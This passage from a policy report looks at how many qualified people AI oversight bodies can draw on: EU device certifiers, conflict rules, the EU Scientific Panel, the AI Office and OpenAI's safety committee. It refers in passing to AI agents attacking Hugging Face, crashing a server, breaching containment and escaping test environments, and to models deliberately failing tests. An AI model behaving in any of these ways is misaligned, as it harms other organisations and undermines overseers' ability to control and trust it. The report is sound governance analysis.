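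The Commission blamed the problem on manufacturers' lack of preparation as well as the limited capacity of the notified bodies. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, compared with almost 23,000 old certificates. The old and new certificates don't correspond one to one, but the gap suggests that many manufacturers had not yet applied. More certifiers would have shortened the wait only for those that had.

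The EU extended the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk products and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers could keep selling their devices under the old certificates if they met certain conditions, such as applying to a notified body by May 2024. The extension kept the devices available to patients but delayed the law's stricter checks by years.

Illinois has allowed just under 18 months between the signing of its audit law and the earliest audits. The EU originally gave notified bodies and manufacturers three years.

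The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make a shortage of auditors less of a problem for AI. Europe has thousands of device makers, while the Illinois law covers very few companies, so a handful of good audit teams might be enough. Illinois also does not require a certificate to sell a model, so a shortage of auditors would not threaten supply as it does with medical devices, and legislators would face less pressure to postpone the law.

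Auditing frontier AI is harder than certifying devices in other ways. Notified bodies had long experience certifying devices under the old rules, and they could work from detailed technical standards. Auditors of frontier AI have no such standards yet. Device makers also change their products slowly enough that a certificate is still useful if it takes 15 months to issue, whereas a frontier developer could release several models in that time.

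*Informing Possible Futures* (2023), a workshop paper on what AI policy can learn from audits in other fields, warns against assuming that competent auditors exist. It adds that training has to continue after an audit system starts, because the system needs a steady supply of new people. The medical-device figures also suggest that legislators should count qualified auditors before they set a deadline. Otherwise, if the auditors aren't ready in time, legislators will have to choose between a delay and weaker checks.

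### How strict conflict rules should be

A body can expand its pool of candidates by accepting people with ties to developers. NTIA said in 2024 that demand for qualified people who also meet the strictest independence requirements could exceed supply, but that lower requirements might make audits less effective.

Supporters of strict exclusion point to financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI assessor who owns shares in the developer has a similar problem, since a bad report could lower their value. Exclusion is also easy to explain to the public, and nobody has to take a conflicted assessor's word that the money made no difference.

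Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a body with independent people who can't do the work. Europe has seen a version of this problem with its Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Auditors must have no conflicts of interest with the companies, and the rules take account of other services they provided in the previous 12 months. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, told the European Commission in 2023 that few organizations were ready to do such large audits and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry. Mozilla wanted a larger and more diverse pool of auditors and did not ask for weaker rules.

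The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much longer experience with waivers. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and they often hold nonbinding votes on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members with a financial conflict normally can't take part, but the FDA may grant a waiver when it needs their expertise. In 2007 Congress imposed a cap on the agency's waiver rate that fell each year, and in 2012 it removed the cap. Opponents of the cap argued that it made seats hard to fill. Critics replied that the FDA was granting fewer waivers than the cap allowed. If so, slow recruitment or unattractive terms explained at least some of the vacancies.

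*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined whether conflicts of interest affected votes at 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Excluding the conflicted voters would often have made the margin less favorable to the drug, but it would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting the researchers could check.

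*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered a longer period and separated different kinds of ties. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review voted in its favor about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors did not show the same bias. The study is observational, so it can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, and people who already liked a company's drugs may have been more likely to work with it.

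For AI, these results support a strict rule against holding shares in the company under audit, but they give much less support to excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry. A former OpenAI researcher who has sold her shares might reasonably assess Google, although the body should ask whether she hopes to go back. Treating all ties alike would exclude her and add little to the body's independence.

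The FDA evidence may also understate the danger that conflicts of interest pose in audits. Other members can outvote one conflicted expert on a committee, and everyone can see how each person voted. An assessor may work alone when deciding which logs to sample or which strange result to investigate, and if that person ignores a problem, no vote records it. Disclosure therefore protects readers less in an audit than on a committee.

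METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Its policy is to reduce other conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure allows scarce experts to keep working, but readers have to judge how much a disclosed tie matters, usually without knowing what the assessor chose to leave out.

A body that can't find an unconflicted expert could use a conflicted one in a limited role. Someone who recently worked for the developer might explain how an internal system works, while an assessor with no ties chooses the evidence and writes the conclusion. Each conflict-of-interest waiver should name the conflict and the missing skill, and it should expire on a set date so that the body has to look for someone else. This arrangement takes more person-days, because two people do a job that one could have done,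 and it works only if the assessor understands the system well enough to disagree with the expert.

### From money to experienced assessors

The supply of assessors is small but not fixed. METR's commitments of about $71 million over six months were more than five times its total contributions for 2024. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026. The British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and the chancellor, John Healey, repeated the figure in his budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Neither source specifies how many years the money must cover. If it covered four years, the institute would gain £30 million a year, an increase of about 45%.

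METR is also finding people who were not already independent assessors. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June METR hired researchers from leading PhD programs and gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. One advantage of hiring new PhDs is that many have never owned shares in a developer.

Not everyone agrees that talent is the main limit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money," because evaluators need a reliable way to pay for their work. He and Barnes could both be right. METR has rich supporters but can't find enough people, while a newer group might know good people but be unable to promise them a salary next year.

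METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. Its team grew from about 20 people in October 2024 to fewer than 50 two years later, at most a 2.5-fold increase. Much of the money is recent, and some may be meant for later years, so the gap will probably be smaller in 2027. Some of the money is also going into higher pay. In May 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By the summer of 2026 its highest advertised salary was 38% above the top of that range. The jobs may differ in seniority, but the increase is consistent with several employers competing for the same few people.

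One body can also grow by hiring staff from another. Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood Research when he worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and by November METR listed him among its technical staff. If he changed employers, METR gained an experienced assessor but the field did not. To know whether its grants are working, a government should count the people who do this work across all organizations.

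Training can add people faster in some skills than in others. Two professional groups, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association, already offer certificates that include AI auditing. ISACA, an association for information-technology auditors, added a credential in 2025. These courses may suit experienced auditors who need to learn about AI controls, which could help with the compliance audits in Illinois. They are much less likely to teach someone to tell whether a frontier model is deliberately failing a test.

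Accreditation also has risks. Faveri and colleagues worry that competing certifiers will lower their standards to offer faster and cheaper courses, and they want governments to set a minimum. NTIA, by contrast, warned that credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators if they are too strict or too few organizations issue them. A sensible minimum would test people on the task they will do. A biologist who judges answers about pathogens shouldn't need to pass an exam on corporate record-keeping if someone else on the team has passed it.

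Demand may grow in the meantime. A bill in the Massachusetts legislature would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to Irwin. If each evaluation took 60 person-days, the same as a release check in the hypothetical body, three a year would take 180 person-days for each developer. That is more than one assessor's 165 available days, and it doesn't include the compliance audit. Nat Purser of AVERI called ongoing audits "a really intensive ask" but did not think they were insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a federal bill she is writing would allow for a transition in which the government does some of the work until enough private verifiers exist.

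No one seems to have measured how long it takes for someone to become an experienced assessor. Hiring alone can be slow. METR may ask candidates to complete a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioral interviews, and a trial of about two days in its office. Successful candidates may then have to give notice, move to another city or sell shares before they can start.

New staff also take time from the people who train them. Suppose a first-year assessor does half the useful work of an experienced one, about 83 person-days, and takes up 40 days of a senior colleague's time. The body gains only 43 person-days that year, about a quarter of the 165 an experienced assessor would provide. If it hires too many beginners at once, its experienced staff could spend so much time teaching that they finish fewer audits.

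These figures are guesses, as is the assumption that hiring takes six months and training a year. Under these assumptions, a body that received its money in August 2026 and started recruiting at once would have its first newly trained assessors around February 2028, about a month after the first audits under the Illinois law can begin.

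## Planning the work of a part-time expert panel

A body that can't wait until 2028 for newly trained assessors can hire experts for part of the year. The experts keep their university or research jobs, so the body doesn't have to match a developer's salary, and it can bring in skills it needs only occasionally. The EU's Scientific Panel, which the European Commission appointed on June 1, 2026, works this way. Its 60 members outnumber METR's full-time staff, but they spend most of their working time on other jobs.

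### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. It caps the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission must base the number on the expected workload and the expertise required, and it chose the maximum for the first term. All 60 terms end together in 2028 unless the Commission renews them.

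At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member, if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. None of them may have more than three. The members listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page come from all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland, with 11 from elsewhere. Seven countries, including France and Germany, already have three. If the panel needed another specialist in biological weapons, the best German candidate would have to wait for a German member to leave.

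National governments pressed for these quotas, as Zenner wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament but was giving his own views, doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise and to choose people who had tested frontier models while working outside the companies that develop them. The Commission had hundreds of applicants to choose from. The final list includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Miles Brundage of AVERI, which suggests that the Commission took at least some of this advice.

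The quotas spread members across countries but not employers. According to the University of Cambridge, three members work at one research center in Cambridge and two others used to work there. A busy term at the center could take several people away from the panel at once.

Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The AI Act defines a provider as a company that puts an AI system or model on the market, which includes far more companies than the frontier developers. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required candidates to declare current investments and any jobs, consulting work and research funding from the previous five years. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes them. A former employee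 of a developer can therefore join, but must declare the job if they held it in those five years.

Members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor who runs a laboratory of 20 people can contribute only their own time to the panel.

### How the panel gets its tasks

The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. When asked, it can also help the national authorities that check products on the market.

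For each task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It has to consider their expertise and availability, any conflicts of interest and security concerns. A member who can no longer do the job must tell the Commission, which then appoints someone else.

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on an alert, but the regulation provides no pay for that. The Commission does cover travel and, in some cases, living expenses, within its budget. This is awkward for a body meant to give independent warnings, because members would have to use their own time to prepare a warning the Office didn't request. Some will do so anyway, but planners shouldn't rely on it.

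Requests from national authorities could take up much of the panel's time. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether each request is necessary and proportionate, and must take the panel's available capacity into account. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. Sixty members make 20 teams of three, so if each of the 27 EU countries made one successful request a year, at least seven teams would have to take a second, in addition to any work for the AI Office itself.

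### From a member's concern to a formal alert

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu and the implementing regulation together describe the procedure:

1. One or more members find grounds for concern. Either the model seems to pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it seems to meet the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities in question if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it.
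2. They write the alert, with the relevant facts, their reasons and the provider's contact details.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled.
4. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure connection. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received it.
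6. The Office either closes the alert or takes action. It can seek information from the provider, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The secretariat also appoints three panel members to advise on the measures, so a successful alert creates another task.

The required majority is of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure can change this by allowing a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. That would save time but also let an alert pass with very little reading.

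Preparing an alert may require records that only the developer has. A rapporteur can then ask the Commission to request them, if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) authorize it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the records and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company.

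Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can formally request a company's records. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. A group of members who start an alert on their own would therefore seem to need an appointment from the secretariat first.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. The Office can refuse even them access if it expects a security problem. When the panel votes on the alert, the other 57 members must rely on what these three can tell them without revealing confidential material. This protects trade secrets and reduces the other members' reading, but it makes the full panel's vote a weaker check than the number of voters suggests.

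The two-week limits apply to the AI Office's decisions, and the other steps take additional time. Suppose the members take one week to prepare a request and collect 20 authorizations, the company takes three weeks to answer, the team takes two weeks to read the records and write the alert, and the vote takes another week. With two weeks for each of the Office's two decisions, the process takes 11 weeks. An alert based on public evidence would skip the request and take five weeks.

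Neither version could inform a decision about a model that testers receive four days before its release. Planners should use alerts for risks that last for months, such as a dangerous capability that several models share. For faster-moving risks, the AI Office has to use its own authority to act without waiting for the panel.

### How much working time 60 members supply

Neither the call for applications nor the implementing regulation sets a minimum number of days. Members promise to "dedicate the necessary effort" to the tasks they accept and to meet the deadlines in the panel's rules of procedure. An unofficial forum post, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, said that the role was not full-time and that members would get specific tasks from time to time.

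Without an official figure, a planner has to assume one. The table converts three assumed commitments into full-time posts of 220 working days a year.

| Days per member each year | Total person-days | Full-time posts | Person-days left after three full-day meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 2.7 | 420 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 5.5 | 1,020 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 8.2 | 1,620 |

If each member works ten days a year, the panel provides less working time than three full-time employees. Even at 30 days each, it provides only as much as about eight. The hypothetical body in the earlier example needed 480 person-days a year to audit one developer, check its releases and investigate one incident. A panel whose members give ten days each couldn't do that work for a single company after setting aside time for three meetings.

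Meetings take up many person-days because everyone attends. One full-day meeting uses 60, as many as a release check in the hypothetical body. The panel held two regular meetings and a special one in its first six months. At that rate it would hold about six a year, and if each took a full day, they would use 360 of the 600 person-days. Meeting online saves travel, and shorter meetings or meetings by subject would save more time.

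A planner could divide a ten-day commitment into three days of meetings, one day for reading and voting on other members' proposals, and six days for assigned tasks. A team of three would then have 18 person-days for its task, less than a third of the time a release check takes. That is enough to review a test plan or write a short opinion on classification, but repeating a developer's evaluations would take far longer.

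How long a part-time panel takes depends on when its members are available as well as on the total amount of work. Three full-time employees could finish an 18-person-day task in six working days, but three professors who can each spare one day a week would need six weeks. The professors would also lose time at the start of each session remembering where they had stopped. A late delivery from the developer would disrupt them more too, because an employee can work on something else while waiting, but a professor may lose their only free day that week.

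An average can hide how much a panel depends on a few members. Suppose 20 members each give 25 days and the other 40 give four. The average is 11 days, but a third of the panel does about three-quarters of the work. Something similar happened with the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook for general-purpose models. Zenner credits much of its success to vice-chairs who had practical expertise and "put in countless hours." He wanted the panel to include people in their 20s and 30s who would do the same.

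A body can avoid some of these surprises by asking each member, before appointment, how many days they can work and in which months. It should then record the days they actually work. After a year, these records would give the body real figures for the table and the Commission evidence for its promised review of the 60-member limit.

### What the AI Office has to supply

An expert panel needs staff to collect documents, identify conflicts of interest, arrange secure access and turn a three-page opinion into a decision. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre do this for the panel. If every day of a member's work required half a day of staff support, a panel working 1,800 person-days would need 900 staff days, or about four full-time posts. The ratio is a guess, but a body that asks its experts for more days will also need more staff time to support them.

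Shortly before the AI Office gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, journalists gave slightly different figures for the staff who would oversee the most advanced ones. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's reporting, put it at 37. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave the fullest breakdown, citing a Commission official who said the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The small differences probably reflect different dates or ways of counting.

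A second figure of 38 is easy to confuse with the size of the safety team. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as expanding by 38 people, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A planner should not count them until the budget passes and people start work, which could take many more months.

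The 38 existing safety staff, working 220 days each, supply 8,360 person-days a year, nearly 14 times what the panel would supply if each member worked ten days. The Office's critics still think it has too few people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reported that the work would probably take more than 150 people, but it gave no calculation and appears to have got Touzet's first name wrong, so its figure deserves little weight.

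Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning cases in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. She wanted enforcement to cover the full range of risks. With about 35 people, the Office can't fully follow both her advice and Touzet's.

The Commission asked for the additional posts so that the Office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks," though it has not publicly conceded that the Office is too small. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the safety unit, said in early 2026 that it was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models. He added that it could, if necessary, move on to formal requests for information, access to models, corrective measures and fines.

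The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole AI Office, ran it in the meantime. Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but he had not worked directly on AI safety. His team includes Simon Möller, who came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. Such departures can badly hurt a small unit, and the published totals don't show how many posts are empty or which skills are missing.

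Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy nonprofit, argued that money alone wouldn't solve the problem. He wanted the Commission to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Part-time experts can supply some of the knowledge the unit lacks, but they can't replace an absent manager, because nobody on a panel can assign the unit's staff or sign off its decisions.

The Office can also hire contractors to build a test or run it on the necessary computers, and a panel member could review the design. But the Office would still need an employee who understands the test well enough to write the contract, notice if the work goes wrong and decide what the result means for enforcement. A unit without such an employee could spend its whole contracting budget on work it can't use.

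### The panel's first six months

The panel's most concrete contribution so far was its response to the summer's security incidents. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on loss of control, on whether people can still monitor new models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every containment breach by a model, any effects of the incidents on the EU, and the changes the companies had made as a result.

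This was a sensible use of part-time experts. A specialist who knows how agents escape from test environments can improve a list of questions in an afternoon, and the Office's staff can then send the questions, press for answers and read them. But the contribution came three months after the attack on Hugging Face, too late for the response, so it helped only with the follow-up.

The panel first met in person on November 23. Members discussed how to define its initial work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was almost six months into a 24-month term, and much of its work was still being planned. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert or formal opinion.

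Some of this delay is outside the members' control. A new body needs time to adopt procedures, elect leaders and learn what its staff want from it, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers only in August. But if the panel needs six months to start and members become less active in their last three, only 15 months of full work remain in each term. A planner could save some of that time by having the first tasks, secure accounts and contracts ready on the day members are appointed.

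Other EU bodies also take up the leaders' time. In the week before the November meeting, the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, briefed both the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026) and the Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies, academics and civil society groups (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A chair with ten days a year would have little time left after a few months like that, so a planner should budget days separately for the chair and vice-chair.

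### How food safety and the UN use part-time experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, has relied on panels of outside scientists for more than 20 years. The panel members are part-time too, but the agency has several hundred permanent staff. Staff scientists collect evidence and help prepare drafts, smaller working groups go through the details, and the panel debates and adopts the opinion. Panel members can therefore spend most of their panel time on scientific judgment.

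EFSA has moved some routine work away from its panels. A national authority writes the first assessment of a pesticide's active ingredient, and EFSA's staff organize a review by experts from other countries. The pesticides panel concentrates on methods and broader scientific questions. The AI Office could divide its work similarly, with staff checking each company's documents and the panel advising on how to check them.

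Good staff support has not made it easy for EFSA to recruit experts. When EU legislators reformed the agency in 2019, they noted that fewer candidates were applying for its panels and wanted national governments to do more to find experts. EFSA also has an advantage over the AI Office, because companies seeking approval for a product must submit a file of studies, often in a standard form, and the product, like a medical device, usually stays the same while scientists examine it.

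The work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI fits more easily into part-time hours. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve three-year terms and summarize research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in an annual report. If each member worked ten days a year, the panel would have 400 person-days, or about 1.8 full-time posts. That might be enough for a report with a known deadline if a secretariat helps with the drafting. The panel doesn't enforce a law or investigate individual companies, so it doesn't need to keep experts ready for an incident.

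### Dividing the work between experts and staff

Part-time experts are most useful for tasks that need rare knowledge for a few days and can wait a week or two between sessions. They can review a proposed biology test, suggest which risks the Office should examine next, or advise on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. They can also look for weaknesses in a draft decision before the company's lawyers do. A panel of 60 can cover more specialties than three full-time employees, even if the total working time is the same.

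Permanent staff should handle work that is continuous, urgent or dependent on detailed knowledge of one company. They need to track incidents, keep test software running, read new documents as they arrive and follow up when a developer promises to fix something. They should also do most of the verification. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three policy groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. A panel member could design such a check, but carrying it out for every major provider every year would take a team.

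The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must first consider whether the appointment would affect the member's independence on any task already in progress. If it would, another member has to take over that task. Lending an expert to an evaluation can therefore delay other panel work, and a planner should deduct the days the expert spends on the evaluation from the panel's total.

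Alerts also work better when panel members and permanent staff divide the work. Members may be the first to notice a danger, because they read new research and talk to colleagues abroad. But a member with six task days a year can't maintain a file on each developer. If permanent staff keep those files current, members can spend their task days judging whether the evidence justifies an alert.

Incidents are the hardest work to plan for, because they need specialists immediately and nobody can predict when they will happen. One solution is to hold 60 of the panel's 600 person-days in reserve, which would provide two members for five days each in up to six incidents a year. The members would have to agree in advance which weeks they could be on call, and the Office would need to arrange their security clearance, equipment and pay before an incident occurred.

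## Assigning experts who hold several posts

An expert who promises to be on call for one body may already have promised the same weeks to another. Few people can oversee frontier developers and several bodies want them, so one person can easily end up with two oversight posts and a full-time job. A body does better to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each extra post than to refuse everyone who holds one, because a blanket refusal would exclude many of its best candidates.

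### Three kinds of overlap

Some experts sit on several committees of one organization. A company director, for example, might both review safety reports and approve spending. The extra seat takes up more meeting days, but one office sets both calendars, so the dates seldom clash. Holding both seats can also help with coordination, because a director who has read that a safety team lacks computing power can raise the problem when the budget comes up. The main danger is that both committees hear from the same executives and miss the same things.

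Some experts hold seats at several organizations. Someone who has seen how one developer isolates its test environments may notice what another has left out, although confidentiality rules often limit how much they can pass on. Nobody coordinates schedules across the organizations, so an expert's commitments can clash. Experts may also have to recuse themselves, which means withdrawing from a matter because of a conflict of interest, and this tends to happen on the matters their organizations care about most.

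The most common combination is probably an oversight seat and a full-time job. Marius Hobbhahn and Miles Brundage, for example, each run an organization and sit on the EU's Scientific Panel. A job in the field keeps an expert's knowledge current, which is valuable when models change every few months. But it takes up most of the week, and when there isn't time for both, most people will put the job that pays their salary first.

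A professor who can spare 30 days a year for outside work and accepts three seats that each need 12 days has committed 36 days, or 120% of the time available, before anything urgent happens. Urgent work in AI oversight also tends to come from several posts at once, because a single incident creates work for several bodies. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's committee had an internal investigation to oversee, METR sent people to OpenAI's offices, and the EU's panel held a special meeting. An expert with a role in all three would have had little work in the spring and more than they could do in the summer and autumn.

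### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has members with all three kinds of overlap. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the committee only made recommendations to the board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was reviewing (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September 2024, after the committee recommended independent governance for safety and security, according to TIME. Zico Kolter became chair.

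The 2025 restructuring divided OpenAI into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. The committee belongs to the Foundation.

| Member | Seats at OpenAI besides the committee | Main outside post |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Foundation board; observer on the company's board | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University |
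| Adam D'Angelo | Both boards | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website (2024) |
| Paul Nakasone | Both boards | Founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University |
| Nicole Seligman | Both boards | Former president of Sony Entertainment; current posts not established here |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation board; observer on the company's board | Senior technical adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

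The list combines information from different dates. Inside Philanthropy listed Kolter and Nakasone as committee members in August 2026, and Christiano joined in September. TIME named D'Angelo and Seligman as members in 2024, and Fortune (2025) still counted four members in November 2025. D'Angelo and Seligman remained on OpenAI's boards in June 2026, so they are probably still on the committee.

The two boards overlap almost completely. In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Two more people joined both boards in July. If nobody has left, the Foundation would have eleven directors with Christiano, nine of them on both boards. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "fragmented governance," which is a reasonable argument for coordination. A director who attends the company's board meetings may hear about a planned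 launch months before the committee has to review it.

The drawback is that three of the committee's five members help run the company whose releases they can stop. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) tries to deal with this by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. That rule limits the reasons they may act on, but it doesn't give them a source of information that the rest of the board lacks.

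Kolter and Christiano are the exceptions, since they can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. OpenAI had promised to have a second director of this kind by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment seems to keep that promise about seven weeks early.

### What the committee can do and what it has done

Delaware News (2025) describes the committee's remit as covering both the development and deployment of models, so the power to halt releases is only part of it. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee should have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count.

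That definition matters for events like those of July 2026. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so there was no release to halt. On July 4, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. If the committee had needed to approve the restart, its part-time members would have had three days, starting on a holiday Saturday, to meet, understand the problem and decide.

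OpenAI has many people who could explain such a problem to the committee. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to a live blog by Lopatto and Field (2026). They run evaluations, build safeguards and apply the company's risk framework. But they work for the company, and the committee has no publicly known staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to describe the committee's work, but his answer does not suggest that the Foundation has a large oversight staff.

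A committee that depends on employees for evidence needs them to speak freely. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right, the committee will hear less from the people who usually notice problems first. Finding out would require interviews that the committee could not have scheduled in January.

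The public record of the committee's decisions is short. In May 2026, Kolter testified about its two formal requests for a delay and said it had met no pushback. The models, dates and reasons are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee found serious problems or only wanted more time to review.

GPT-6 Astra is the most important recent case. OpenAI classified the model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework, before it had updated the framework to explain which safeguards such a model needs. It then released Astra in early September. The committee makes the final decision on such releases, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The committee was also responsible for overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, on which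 OpenAI had published its technical report only on August 26.

The same few part-time members therefore received two large tasks within weeks. They may have handled both well, but the public evidence doesn't show what the committee asked for before Astra's release, how long it had or who took part. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time Cadena 3's report appeared.

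### Christiano's two posts

On September 9, 2026, about a week after Astra's release began, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He will continue to advise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

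According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano, in his role as a senior technical adviser at the center, will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations," whichever company developed the model. The recusal covers only his government work. On OpenAI's committee, he can still take part in decisions about OpenAI's models, which is the reason for having him there.

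Most of the burden therefore falls on the government. The Foundation's announcement describes Christiano's work at the center as evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that affect national security. He can presumably still advise on standards and other general questions, but a small agency has lost an experienced evaluator for its central task. The broad recusal still makes sense, because if it covered only OpenAI's models, he could examine an unreleased Google model one week and attend an OpenAI board meeting the next.

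The recusal also means he will not have to test a major OpenAI release for the government and review it for the committee in the same week.

The footnote doesn't cover some situations. If the center found a serious weakness in an OpenAI model and the company disputed the result, the committee would have to decide whom to believe, and Christiano would be judging his government colleagues' work. He may also remember confidential details about other developers' models from earlier evaluations. The announcement has no rule for either case and doesn't state who will monitor the recusal or whether he still owns any OpenAI shares from his time there. Other rules, such as federal ethics law, may cover some of this. According to Cadena 3, the recusal will not calm wider concerns about the AI industry's influence on policy.

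Christiano brings expertise and a willingness to disagree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. A member with that view is less likely to share the blind spots of colleagues who also sit on the company's board. He also wants the public to judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the committee would have to publish much more about its own work.

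### What studies of corporate boards found

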